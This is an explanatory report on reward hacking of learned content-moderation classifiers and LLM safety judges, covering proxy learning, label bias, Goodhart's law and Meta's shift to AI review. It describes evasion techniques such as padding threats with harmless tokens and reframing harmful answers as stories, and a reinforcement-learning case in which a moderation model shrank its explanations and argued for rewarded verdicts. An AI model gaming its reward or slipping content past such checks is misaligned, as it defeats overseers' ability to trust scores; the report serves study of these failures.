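# Reward hacking of learned classifiers used for content moderation

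## What a moderation classifier does and what it means to game one

A moderation classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a piece of text, an image or a video is to break a content policy. This harm score runs from 0 (judged safe) to 1 (judged violating). Platforms rely on these models because users post too much for people to review it all. Users posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

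The policy is a written standard of what the platform allows, and the harm score only stands in for it. The classifier learns a pattern from examples, and this learned proxy overlaps with the policy but doesn't match it exactly, so some content gets a better score than it should. Reward hacking means getting a better score by exploiting that gap. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by giving it numerical rewards for its outputs, but a person who rewords a post until it stays up is doing much the same thing, and so is a search program that tries thousands of variants. In this report, "optimiser" means anything that shapes content in response to the score.

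### The path of one post

In 2024 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament. Meta's automated systems had flagged the video 45 times as a possible breach of the company's rule against violence and incitement. Two human reviewers then disagreed about whether it broke the rule. Policy specialists found no violation, Meta referred the case to the Board, and the Board agreed with the specialists. Few posts get this much attention, but the same automated systems screen all of them.

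Building a moderation classifier starts with a written rule, which has to cover threats, jokes, song lyrics and news footage. People apply the rule to many example posts and label each one as violating or acceptable. These labels can differ from what the rule says. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind a widely used classifier called Perspective API, publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw's labelling scheme let annotators label a comment toxic when it met only one of the two conditions.

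Developers train the model by running labelled posts through it and gradually adjusting its internal weights until its output is near 1 for violating posts and near 0 for the rest. Nobody chooses which features of a post the model ends up relying on. The trained model then gives each new post a score. Perspective's scores, for instance, reflect the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, on the assumption that half of all comments are, which isn't true of real comment sections. A score of 0.8 for the parliament video would not measure how bad the speech is or what share of readers would object to it.

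The platform sets a threshold, the harm score above which it blocks a post, labels it or sends it to a person. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a separate system that picks the action, such as deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to human review. If a company deleted posts scoring above 0.95 and sent those above 0.7 to human review, the video would go to a reviewer. Meta's *How technology detects violations* explains that most violating posts on its platforms never reach a reviewer, because software removes them automatically, often before anyone has seen them. If the user appeals, a person or an automated system reviews the post again. The verdict can then become training data for the next version of the classifier, and Meta chooses cases for human review partly for this purpose.

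### Counting the errors

A false positive is an acceptable post that the classifier scores as violating. A false negative is a violating post that it scores as acceptable. The table shows the number of each for a hypothetical platform where 1,000 of 100,000 posts break the policy.

| | Flagged | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 720 | 280 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 80 (false positives) | 98,920 | 99,000 |
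| Total | 800 | 99,200 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that really violate the policy, here 720 out of 800, or 90 percent. The numbers in the flagged column are realistic. Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it removed less than 1 percent of all content, and less than 0.1 percent in error, with precision above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 the averages were around 91 and 92 percent, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Precision* explains that people measure this by relabeling a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two reviewers per post and a third to settle disagreements.

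Precision leaves out the 280 violating posts that stayed up. A company can usually increase precision by raising the threshold, but then more violations stay up. Precision is also an average, so it can hide poor performance on particular kinds of content. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part essay for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), York and McSherry (2026) cite internal Meta documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which said that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time.

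### Kinds of classifier

Platforms automated moderation long before they had models like today's. EFF traces the history back to spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of a file with those of known illegal files. A keyword list is a fixed set of rules that people wrote and can read. *Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, accordingly treats matching tools and predictive models as separate technologies.

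The simplest predictive model is a word-statistics filter. It counts how often each word appears in violating and in acceptable examples, gives the word a weight based on those counts, and scores a new post by combining the weights of its words. Word order doesn't affect the score. A threat and a victim's complaint that quotes it share most of their words, so they get similar scores.

Neural classifiers take word order and phrasing into account. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled posts. Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, became the standard tool of this kind. It was free, covered 18 languages, and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, some of them from the comment sections of the *New York Times* and Vox Media. It scored each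 text in isolation, so a sentence got the same result regardless of who wrote it or to whom. Hartmann and colleagues note that it also ignored everything after the first 501 characters.

Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw is not offering users direct help in moving elsewhere. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this sort has fallen. To keep the old scores available for study, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's results for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

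Its successors are mostly large language models. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take a policy written in ordinary prose as part of their input and judge a text against it. A developer can use the probability that the model assigns to the answer "unsafe" as a harm score. A general-purpose language model can do the same job, and is then called an LLM judge. OpenAI's free moderation service instead uses a fixed list of thirteen categories. Written policies are a large practical gain because a platform can change its policy by rewriting a paragraph instead of collecting new labels and retraining the model. But how the model interprets that paragraph still depends on its training. The gap between score and policy may be narrower or lie in different places, and nobody can find it by reading the prompt.

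### Four uses of the score

The oldest use of moderation classifiers is screening users' posts. Companies that run chatbots now also use one classifier to check what the user asks and another to check what the chatbot answers. Developers use classifiers while training language models, either to delete text with high harm scores from the training data or to make a low harm score part of the reward. Researchers use them to grade safety tests: they give a finished model a set of prompts, score its replies, and report the share that scores above a threshold.

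The last two uses are common but easy to overlook because the public doesn't see them. Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that used Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61, compared with 50 that measured online discussion and 83 that used it as a baseline for comparing other detectors.

Each use exposes the score to a different optimiser. A person trying to get a post past moderation learns only whether it stayed up, and may lose their account in the process. A training run that rewards low harm scores repeatedly adjusts the model using an exact score for every output. In safety testing, the optimiser can be a well-meaning developer who builds several versions of a model and releases the one with the best result. Hartmann and colleagues argue that when the same classifier both filters the training data and grades the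 finished model, its errors go unnoticed at both stages, because a model that has inherited those errors scores well on a test that contains them.

A moderation classifier can also give the same text a different score after it is retrained. Jigsaw retrained Perspective, its toxicity classifier, from time to time without assigning version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard collection of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The update also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark.

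### Gaming and ordinary mistakes

Most classifier errors have nothing to do with reward hacking. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that a bug more than doubled the company's false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025. Nobody gained from the error or could have reproduced it. If the Board's reading is right, the 45 flags on the parliament video were also mistaken, but there is no sign that anybody had shaped the video to attract them.

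An optimiser can use a classifier's error for reward hacking if it can find the error and reproduce it. Finding it requires feedback, either the score itself or its visible consequences. Reproducing it requires that the error affect a kind of content rather than a single unusual item. An exploit is a kind of content that the classifier reliably scores wrongly and that an optimiser can produce repeatedly. A training process will settle on an exploit if doing so raises the reward, even though the process has no intent to deceive.

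The 280 false negatives in the table come from posts as people ordinarily write them. If some of those posts share a property that anyone can copy, next month's count could be 2,800 with the same classifier and threshold. An error rate measured on ordinary posts does not predict such an increase.

An exploit can make violating content score as safe or harmless content score as harmful. As an example of the first kind of error, Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. People who write in Hindi are not gaming the classifier, but anyone who notices a difference that large and regular can exploit it. As an example of the second, Jigsaw's own early evaluations showed that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity. A malicious person who knows what triggers a removal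 can use such false positives to try to get somebody else's content removed. False positives can also distort training. A model that loses reward whenever a subject comes up will learn to avoid the subject, which improves its harm score but makes it less useful to the people whose lives the subject concerns.

### Meta's move to AI review in 2026

These errors matter more when a platform leaves more of its moderation to classifiers, and that share is growing fast at Meta, the largest social media company. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would bring more advanced AI systems into content enforcement across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models and that the vendors include Accenture. People will still make the most serious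 decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The tasks that Meta considers better suited to machines include those where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams, which are also the areas where people try hardest to game the classifier.

In 2025 language models handled about half of the requests that Meta once sent to human reviewers, and the company planned to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites these figures from the *Financial Times* and adds that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions. A company that employs fewer reviewers will have fewer new decisions to train the next model on.

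Meta defended the change in a statement to the *Guardian* in November 2026, saying that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and found 10 percent more actual violations. If people had made every decision in the table above, and if "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the new systems would cut those removals from 80 to about 70 and raise the violations caught from 720 to 792, which would be a real gain across hundreds of billions of posts.

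Employees gave the *Guardian* a very different account, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They called the change a "mess" and said that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay, while users find it harder to get wrong decisions reversed. Some of the remaining teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff. Meta disputed the account and pointed out that users can appeal.

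Both accounts could be accurate. Meta's figures are averages, and the quoted statement does not break them down by language or type of violation, so a system could beat human reviewers overall and still do badly in the cases the employees describe. The employees gave no error rates. One published trend supports Meta's account. Views of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent of the total in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent by the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. But Meta said in March that it was also starting to use AI to help measure how common violating content is. If the models used for measurement miss some of the same violations as those used for enforcement, the posts that fool both will also be missing from the statistics.

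There is less evidence about deliberate gaming. The most relevant evidence in Meta's March announcement is a claim that the new systems stop 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. This is some evidence of resistance to gaming, because scammers adapt to whatever blocks them, but the figure counts only failed attempts.

Outside bodies have mostly accepted the change and argued about its terms. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results. In October the Board opened a study of moderation by language models, for which it has had early, confidential access to Meta's system. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights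 When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks the public, among other things, how such systems should be tested and audited.

The EFF, which in 2020 had called for the pandemic's automated moderation to be temporary, now treats automation as permanent and asks under what conditions companies should use it. It considers failures predictable when software has to make complex judgements about language and context at scale, though it grants that automation can spare people from viewing horrific material. Its eight recommendations include that automated tools should help human moderators rather than replace them, that companies should regularly audit the tools for bias, and that lawmakers should not mandate them. The EFF also wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly. This matters for gaming because a person who rereads the post against the written policy does not depend on the classifier's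 learned proxy.

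## How a classifier learns a proxy instead of the policy

Developers train a conventional moderation classifier on posts that annotators have labeled as violating the policy or not, without giving it the policy itself. The labels are its only source of information about how the annotators understood the rule, and training will use anything in the posts that helps predict those labels.

### What training rewards

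The word-statistics filter is the easiest model to follow through training. It adds the weights of a post's words to a constant called the bias, and a standard formula turns the sum *s* into a harm score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, large positive sums give scores near 1, and large negative sums give scores near 0.

In one common method, training begins with every weight at zero. For each labelled post, the program subtracts the score from the label (1 for violating, 0 for acceptable) and adds a small fraction of the difference to the weight of every word in the post. Suppose a violating post scores 0.3. The difference is 0.7, so the weight of every word in the post rises slightly, including both the threatening words and "the". Acceptable posts lower the weights of their words. "The" appears in both kinds of post, so the increases and decreases in its weight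 roughly cancel. A threatening word appears mainly in violating posts, so it ends up with a high weight. An innocent word that tends to appear beside it can end up with a high weight too.

The weights stop changing when the pushes cancel for every word, which happens when the average score of the posts containing a word equals the share of those posts that annotators labelled violating. This condition depends only on scores, words and labels, so it is the same whether or not the policy covers the word.

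In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) examined 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which Jigsaw used to train an early toxicity classifier. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of comments overall. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the training comments had a similar share, then roughly 58 percent of those containing the word were toxic, and a word filter would have to bring their average score to about 0.58. Insults in those comments would raise the average, but if it were still too low, training would increase the weight on the word "gay" itself. This can happen even if annotators labelled every comment correctly.

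### A filter small enough to check by hand

In an example filter with made-up weights, the bias is −1 because most posts are acceptable. Two suspect tokens (words or parts of words) have a weight of +2 each, and tokens typical of harmless posts have a weight of −0.6 each.

| Message | Sum | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| No token with a weight | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| One suspect token | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Two suspect tokens | 3.0 | 0.95 |
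| Two suspect tokens and three harmless ones | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Two suspect tokens and six harmless ones | −0.6 | 0.35 |

Suppose, as before, that a company deletes posts scoring above 0.95 and sends those above 0.7 to human review. The message with two suspect tokens scores 0.953, so the company deletes it. Adding six harmless tokens to the end lowers the score enough that the message stays up and no reviewer sees it, though its meaning to the recipient is the same.

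Each of these weights may be reasonable. In ordinary posts, tokens like those six are a sign that the post is acceptable, and a filter that ignored them would make more errors. But the filter adds up evidence token by token, so it cannot represent the fact that a threat followed by pleasant words is still a threat.

### What changes when the model reads context

A neural classifier can represent that fact. Each token's effect on the score depends on the tokens around it, so the same word can raise the score a lot in a threat and hardly at all in a news report. Adding harmless words to a threat does not necessarily lower its score.

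However, training rewards the model for using context only if some of the examples require it. If every training post with the two suspect tokens is a violation, a network that reacts to the tokens alone fits the labels as well as one that distinguishes a threat from a quotation. Dixon and colleagues used a neural network that could use context, and it still gave high scores to harmless sentences about gay people. They explain that with too little data "the model has no error signal that would require these distinctions".

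A neural network that reads context can also learn shortcuts that a word filter can't, such as relying on a text's tone, dialect, layout or opening. Toxic comments in the Wikipedia data tended to be short, and the network was sensitive to length, so the researchers had to match lengths when they added new examples. Nobody can find such a shortcut by reading through the weights, because no single weight represents it.

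A classifier's scores can differ from the policy for three main reasons. Labels can miss the policy, harmless features can accompany violations so often that the model treats them as signs of one, and users can post content unlike anything in the training data. A wrong score alone isn't enough to identify which of these caused it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists several possible causes of the link between identity words and toxicity, including who takes part online, who does the labelling and how developers choose the items to label. Experiments can sometimes distinguish between these causes.

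### Features that accompany violations

Dixon and colleagues ran such an experiment. They wrote sentence templates, some harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and some hateful, and filled them with a wide range of identity terms to make 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Only the identity term changes within a template, so any difference in score must come from the term. They measured how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate and added up these differences. The total for their classifier was 74.13, compared with zero for a classifier that has the same false positive rate for every term.

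They then retrained the network with 4,620 extra Wikipedia passages, chosen so that the most affected identity terms also appeared in plenty of harmless text. The total fell to 52.94. With the same number of randomly chosen passages, it was 77.72, so the improvement didn't come from having more data. The original labels and the network's design stayed the same throughout, which is good evidence that the mix of examples caused much of the bias. But about 70 percent of the measured unevenness remained.

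The standard test would not have revealed any of this, because a shortcut that works on most ordinary posts barely lowers the result of a test made of such posts. On ordinary comments, a common measure of how well scores separate toxic from harmless text, where 1 is perfect, was 0.960 before the change and 0.959 after it.

Perspective, Jigsaw's public classifier, had the same problem on a larger scale. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) lists its scores from August 2017 for statements of identity. "I am a man" scored 0.20, "I am a woman" 0.42 and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87. Jigsaw later rebalanced its data, and some of these scores improved. When Jiang and Vosoughi audited the tool on tweets in 2020, swearing was the strongest predictor of a high score. A startled question about a spider web, with one swear word, scored 0.91, while a tweet calling immigrants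 "invaders" scored 0.47.

In 2022 Jigsaw announced a new generation of its Perspective model. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested it on SASS, a benchmark of 250 short texts they wrote in ten categories. Eight categories cover kinds of toxic remark, such as blackmail, sarcasm and sexual harassment, and the other two contain neutral sentences and harmless ones likely to look toxic. Perspective caught 5 percent of the texts that the researchers considered toxic. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of violations caught, was 0.08. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020 with no special training for the task, scored 0.61 after seeing two examples.

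Those figures are weak evidence of how often Perspective failed in normal use. For each toxic category, the researchers selected 15 texts that Perspective scored below 0.5, then wrote ten more using what they had learned. They also assigned the human scores themselves, assuming that a reader would take each text in the worst way. Perspective and GPT-3 performed similarly on 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech benchmark, with F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.52. SASS does show that people could find whole categories of content that Perspective missed by trying sentences and looking at the scores. It also includes 18 harmless sentences with swear words, all of which Perspective rated toxic.

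*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five widely used commercial moderation services and found that, like these early models, they relied heavily on the names of groups. They missed hateful messages that use coded language instead of naming a group, especially messages about LGBTQIA+ people and people with disabilities. They also flagged too much speech that argues against hatred, because it names the groups it defends.

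### Labels that miss the policy

Adding harmless examples helps when the existing labels are right, but much less when annotators have misapplied the rule, because the model then learns to repeat their mistakes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied this with African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans though not unique to them. Some words that AAE speakers use in a friendly or neutral way can sound like insults to outsiders.

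They took two widely used collections of labelled tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, and used a separate model of word use to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. In the smaller collection, the correlation between this estimate and the label "offensive" was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the larger, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35.

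A classifier trained on the smaller collection labeled 46.3 percent of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of inoffensive tweets in English associated with white users. The original annotators had judged all these tweets inoffensive, so the classifier was stricter on AAE than they were. Its overall accuracy was still higher on AAE tweets, at 94.3 percent against 87.5 percent, because so few of them were labeled inoffensive that errors on those tweets barely affected the average.

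The correlations alone don't prove that the labels were wrong, since tweets in one dialect could have been more offensive in these collections. Sap and colleagues therefore had new annotators rate 1,351 of the tweets. Some saw only the text, some also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and some were told to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of AAE tweets as offensive to anyone was 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in both of the others. The text was the same, so part of the original rating must have come from what annotators didn't know or consider. The experiment doesn't show which rating is correct. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have given lower ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

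The usual way of combining labels can widen the gap further. Developers often ask several people about each text and train the model on the share who answered yes. Piedras and colleagues argue that this builds in the majority's view, so a remark that drives a small group out of a discussion gets a low score if most annotators would have stayed. Jigsaw's written definition of toxicity was based on whether a comment was likely to make someone leave, and didn't require that person to be typical.

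### Content unlike the training data

Training constrains a model's scores only on content similar to its training data. On other content, the score depends on how the model happens to extend the patterns it learned, so good results on familiar material don't guarantee accuracy there. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,642 human-labelled outputs and found that their accuracy often fell to near chance on material unlike what their developers had validated them on.

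Slang and current events make this a problem for any model that stays in use. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, collected 194 prompts whose safety depends on expressions or events from after July 2024, close to the training cutoff of the models they tested. Adding a short explanation of the new term to the judge's input raised F1 by 0.06 on average. The gain is useful and requires no retraining, but someone first has to notice the new term and write the explanation.

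### When the policy is in the prompt

An LLM judge receives the written policy as part of its input, which seems to avoid much of this problem. To test whether judges use the policy, Alloula and colleagues had 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three specialised safety models, classify prompts as safe or unsafe with and without a written policy. Accuracy against human labels differed by only about 0.02.

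The policy resembled those of the big AI companies, which may explain this result, since a judge that had learned similar rules in training would have gained little from reading it. To test this, the researchers changed the policy. In one version, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. In another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject counted as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15 percent of their verdicts, but they changed about 5 percent.

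The judge models had no general difficulty following instructions. When the researchers kept the altered rules but removed every reference to safety and asked the models to sort prompts into "1" and "2", the models followed the changes more than twice as well. Most judges also handled an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although some, including the Claude models, got 15 to 45 percent of cases wrong when the prompts were harmful in the ordinary sense. The most plausible explanation is that the word "unsafe" leads the models to apply a boundary they learned in training, which the written policy shifts only a little. A platform that rewrites a paragraph of its policy may therefore change fewer decisions than it expects. Choosing the most adaptable judge also has a drawback, because such a judge is easier to mislead with false information.

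*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) found something similar with reclaimed slurs, which a community has taken over to express pride or friendship. The study compared the judgements of eight language models, four of them built for moderation, with those of community members on 300 posts. No model reliably agreed with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. An explanation that cites the policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy determined the decision.

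### Style as a shortcut for LLM judges

Chatbots usually refuse dangerous requests with an apology, so in their training data an apology is a good sign of a safe answer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether models judging safety rely on that sign. They showed 11 models two copies of the same chatbot answer, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The right response is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net preference of 97 percent in the detailed results and "up to 98%" in the paper's summary.

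This figure comes from an artificial comparison, in which the copies differed only in the apology. A more realistic test compared answers from two different chatbots, with the apology added to all of one chatbot's answers. The apology changed that chatbot's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, while changing the order of the two answers changed it by up to 29. Shifts of this size can still reverse the ranking of two similar chatbots.

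The judges didn't all share the same bias. One model, Command R, favored answers without apologies, but apologies had almost no effect on a larger model from the same family. A judge's agreement with human raters was a poor predictor of its resistance to bias. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, did better than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected its judgments.

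In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. A human annotator who hadn't seen the original labels gave almost exactly the same verdicts on the new versions. Four specialised safety judges were less consistent. When the harmful answers were rewritten as stories, the share scored as safe rose from 12 to 36 percent for the classifier from the safety benchmark HarmBench, from 50 to 70 percent for Google's ShieldGemma, and from 2 to 12 percent for WildGuard, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

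The test had only 50 harmful answers, so those increases amount to 12, ten and five extra misses, and their exact sizes are uncertain. The direction of the effect also varied by judge and format: Meta's Llama Guard missed slightly fewer harmful stories but flagged more harmless ones, and bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. Nobody had designed the story format to fool a judge, so it is a fair example of the shortcuts an optimiser could come across by chance.

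### A moderator that games its own reward

Developers can also train a moderation model by reinforcement learning, and the model can then exploit a gap in its own reward. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened at Meta. The models there read a policy and a piece of content, write out their reasoning and then give a verdict. Expert labels take months to collect, and this method needs few of them. A few hundred examples often worked as well as tens of thousands did in ordinary fine-tuning.

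For each item, the model being trained writes a group of answers. The training program gives every answer a reward and compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. At first the reward depended only on whether the final verdict matched the label, so a careful explanation earned the same reward as an empty one if both ended in the right verdict. During training, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until they consisted of little more than "true" or "false", and performance soon stopped improving.

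The rate of factual errors in the explanations fell, which made the collapse look like progress. Liu and colleagues attribute most of that drop to length, since shorter explanations make fewer claims that could be wrong. Models first trained on worked examples kept the form of an explanation but made more factual errors. They tended to argue plausibly for the verdict that would earn the reward, whether or not the policy supported their arguments.

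The researchers responded by splitting the reward into four equal parts. One still checked the verdict. Two others checked that the answer followed the required format and stayed within a target length range. The fourth checked the reasoning against a rubric of specific questions about whether the model had applied the policy correctly. The table gives F1 on one of Meta's moderation tasks for two small open models from the Qwen family.

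| Parts of the reward | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Verdict, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Verdict, format, length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Rewarding length alone did not improve one of the models, which makes sense because a model can write more without reasoning better. The rubric reward produced the larger and more consistent gain. The estimates are rough, and the plausible ranges for Qwen 3 8B overlap. They are 0.41 to 0.58 without the length and rubric rewards and 0.51 to 0.71 with them.

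Either a person or an LLM judge graded the explanations against the rubric. A model rewarded by an LLM judge can learn to write explanations that suit the judge's shortcuts. Rubric scores kept rising through most of training, which could mean that the reasoning was improving or that the model was learning to please the grader. The rise in F1 is better evidence of real improvement, because F1 depends on whether the verdicts match the labels, not on how convincing the explanations sound.

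## What optimisation does to an imperfect score

A classifier that scores ordinary posts well can still fail once somebody starts choosing posts for their scores. An optimiser looking for low harm scores will find the classifier's mistakes far more often than ordinary users do. The damage depends on the kind of mistake, how extensively the optimiser searches and how difficult it is to change the content.

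### When a score can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a proxy, which the optimiser tries to raise, with the true objective. The two are hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true objective. If J stands for the average reward that a behaviour earns, this means that there are two behaviours, a and b, for which

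J_proxy(a) < J_proxy(b) and J_true(a) > J_true(b)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with three rooms that matter equally. If its reward covers the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the robot can't earn more by leaving fewer rooms clean. If the reward covers only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though fewer rooms end up clean.

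The aim of moderation is to lower both the average harm score and the average harm. A harm score is hackable if some change in what a person or model writes lowers the average score but raises the average harm.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable when the optimiser can adjust its behaviour continuously, as training does when it shifts the probabilities of a model's answers. An unhackable proxy must then rank all behaviours exactly as the true objective does, except in trivial cases such as a proxy that gives every behaviour the same value. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The problem remains even if we consider only behaviours that already do well on the proxy.

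Even a classifier that ranks every text correctly can fail this condition. Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to a message.

| Reply | True harm | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0 |
| Rude | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Threatening | 1 | 1 |

A model that gives a harmless reply 60 percent of the time and a threat 40 percent of the time has an average harm of 0.4 and an average score of 0.4. A model that is always rude has an average harm of 0.5 and an average score of 0.3. Training that moves from the first model to the second lowers the average score, as intended, but makes the replies more harmful on average. To rule this out, the score would have to rise by the same amount for every unit of harm, which no classifier trained on labels will do exactly.

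However, Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the optimiser can choose only from a finite set of behaviours. A developer who uses the scores above to choose among an always-harmless, an always-rude and an always-threatening model will choose correctly.

"Hackable" also means only that a bad change exists, and an optimiser may never find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, calls it "clearly too restrictive" and starts instead from a proxy that tracks the true objective under some reference behaviour. In the formal version quoted in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a worse true result than the reference behaviour did. A developer probably cares most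 about whether training made the true result better or worse. If a chatbot's answers start with an average harm of 0.2 and training lowers the score to 0.02 but the harm only to 0.1, the score is misleading, but the training still helped. If harm ends at 0.3, the training did damage.

Optimising an imperfect score can be safe if its error is small everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short proof that if a proxy is always within ε of the true objective, optimising the proxy gives a result at most 2ε worse than the true optimum. If a harm score is never off by more than 0.05, the lowest-scoring post is at most 0.1 more harmful than the least harmful post available, because the score can understate the harm of the first by 0.05 and overstate the harm of the second by 0.05. But a test of a classifier measures its errors only on a sample of posts. It doesn't limit the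 errors on posts outside the sample, which an optimiser can also search.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

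The mildest is regressional. Any imperfect score is the sum of true harm and an error:

score = harm + error

Choosing replies with low scores favours both replies that are less harmful and replies whose harm the classifier underestimates. Suppose a score is the sum of harm and error, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A developer has a model write many replies and keeps one that scores 0.2 below the average. Because harm and error vary equally, on average half of that difference comes from each, so the reply is expected to be only 0.1 less harmful than average.

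Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

expected change in harm = change in score × Var(harm) / (Var(harm) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the error's variance is a quarter of the harm's, the developer gets 80 percent of the apparent improvement. Anyone who knows the two variances can discount the score in advance, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat. Under these assumptions, choosing lower scores never increases the expected harm.

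The reassurance depends on the normal distribution, in which huge errors almost never occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, the highest scores can correspond to worse results. A classifier that relies on a shortcut may well have such errors, since it is right about most posts and badly wrong about a few kinds.

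In the extremal form, the optimiser produces content for which the pattern in the training data no longer holds. The threat padded with harmless words in the earlier word-filter example is such a case, since ordinary posts rarely combine the two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Developers can't allow for this error in advance because it doesn't appear in their test data.

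The causal form comes from acting on a sign of the problem instead of its cause. If a platform automatically masks swear words, harm scores will probably fall, because classifiers often treat swearing as a strong sign of toxicity. But the targets are harassed no less than before. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat. Even if the classifier was accurate before, masking breaks the link between swearing and harassment that the score relied on.

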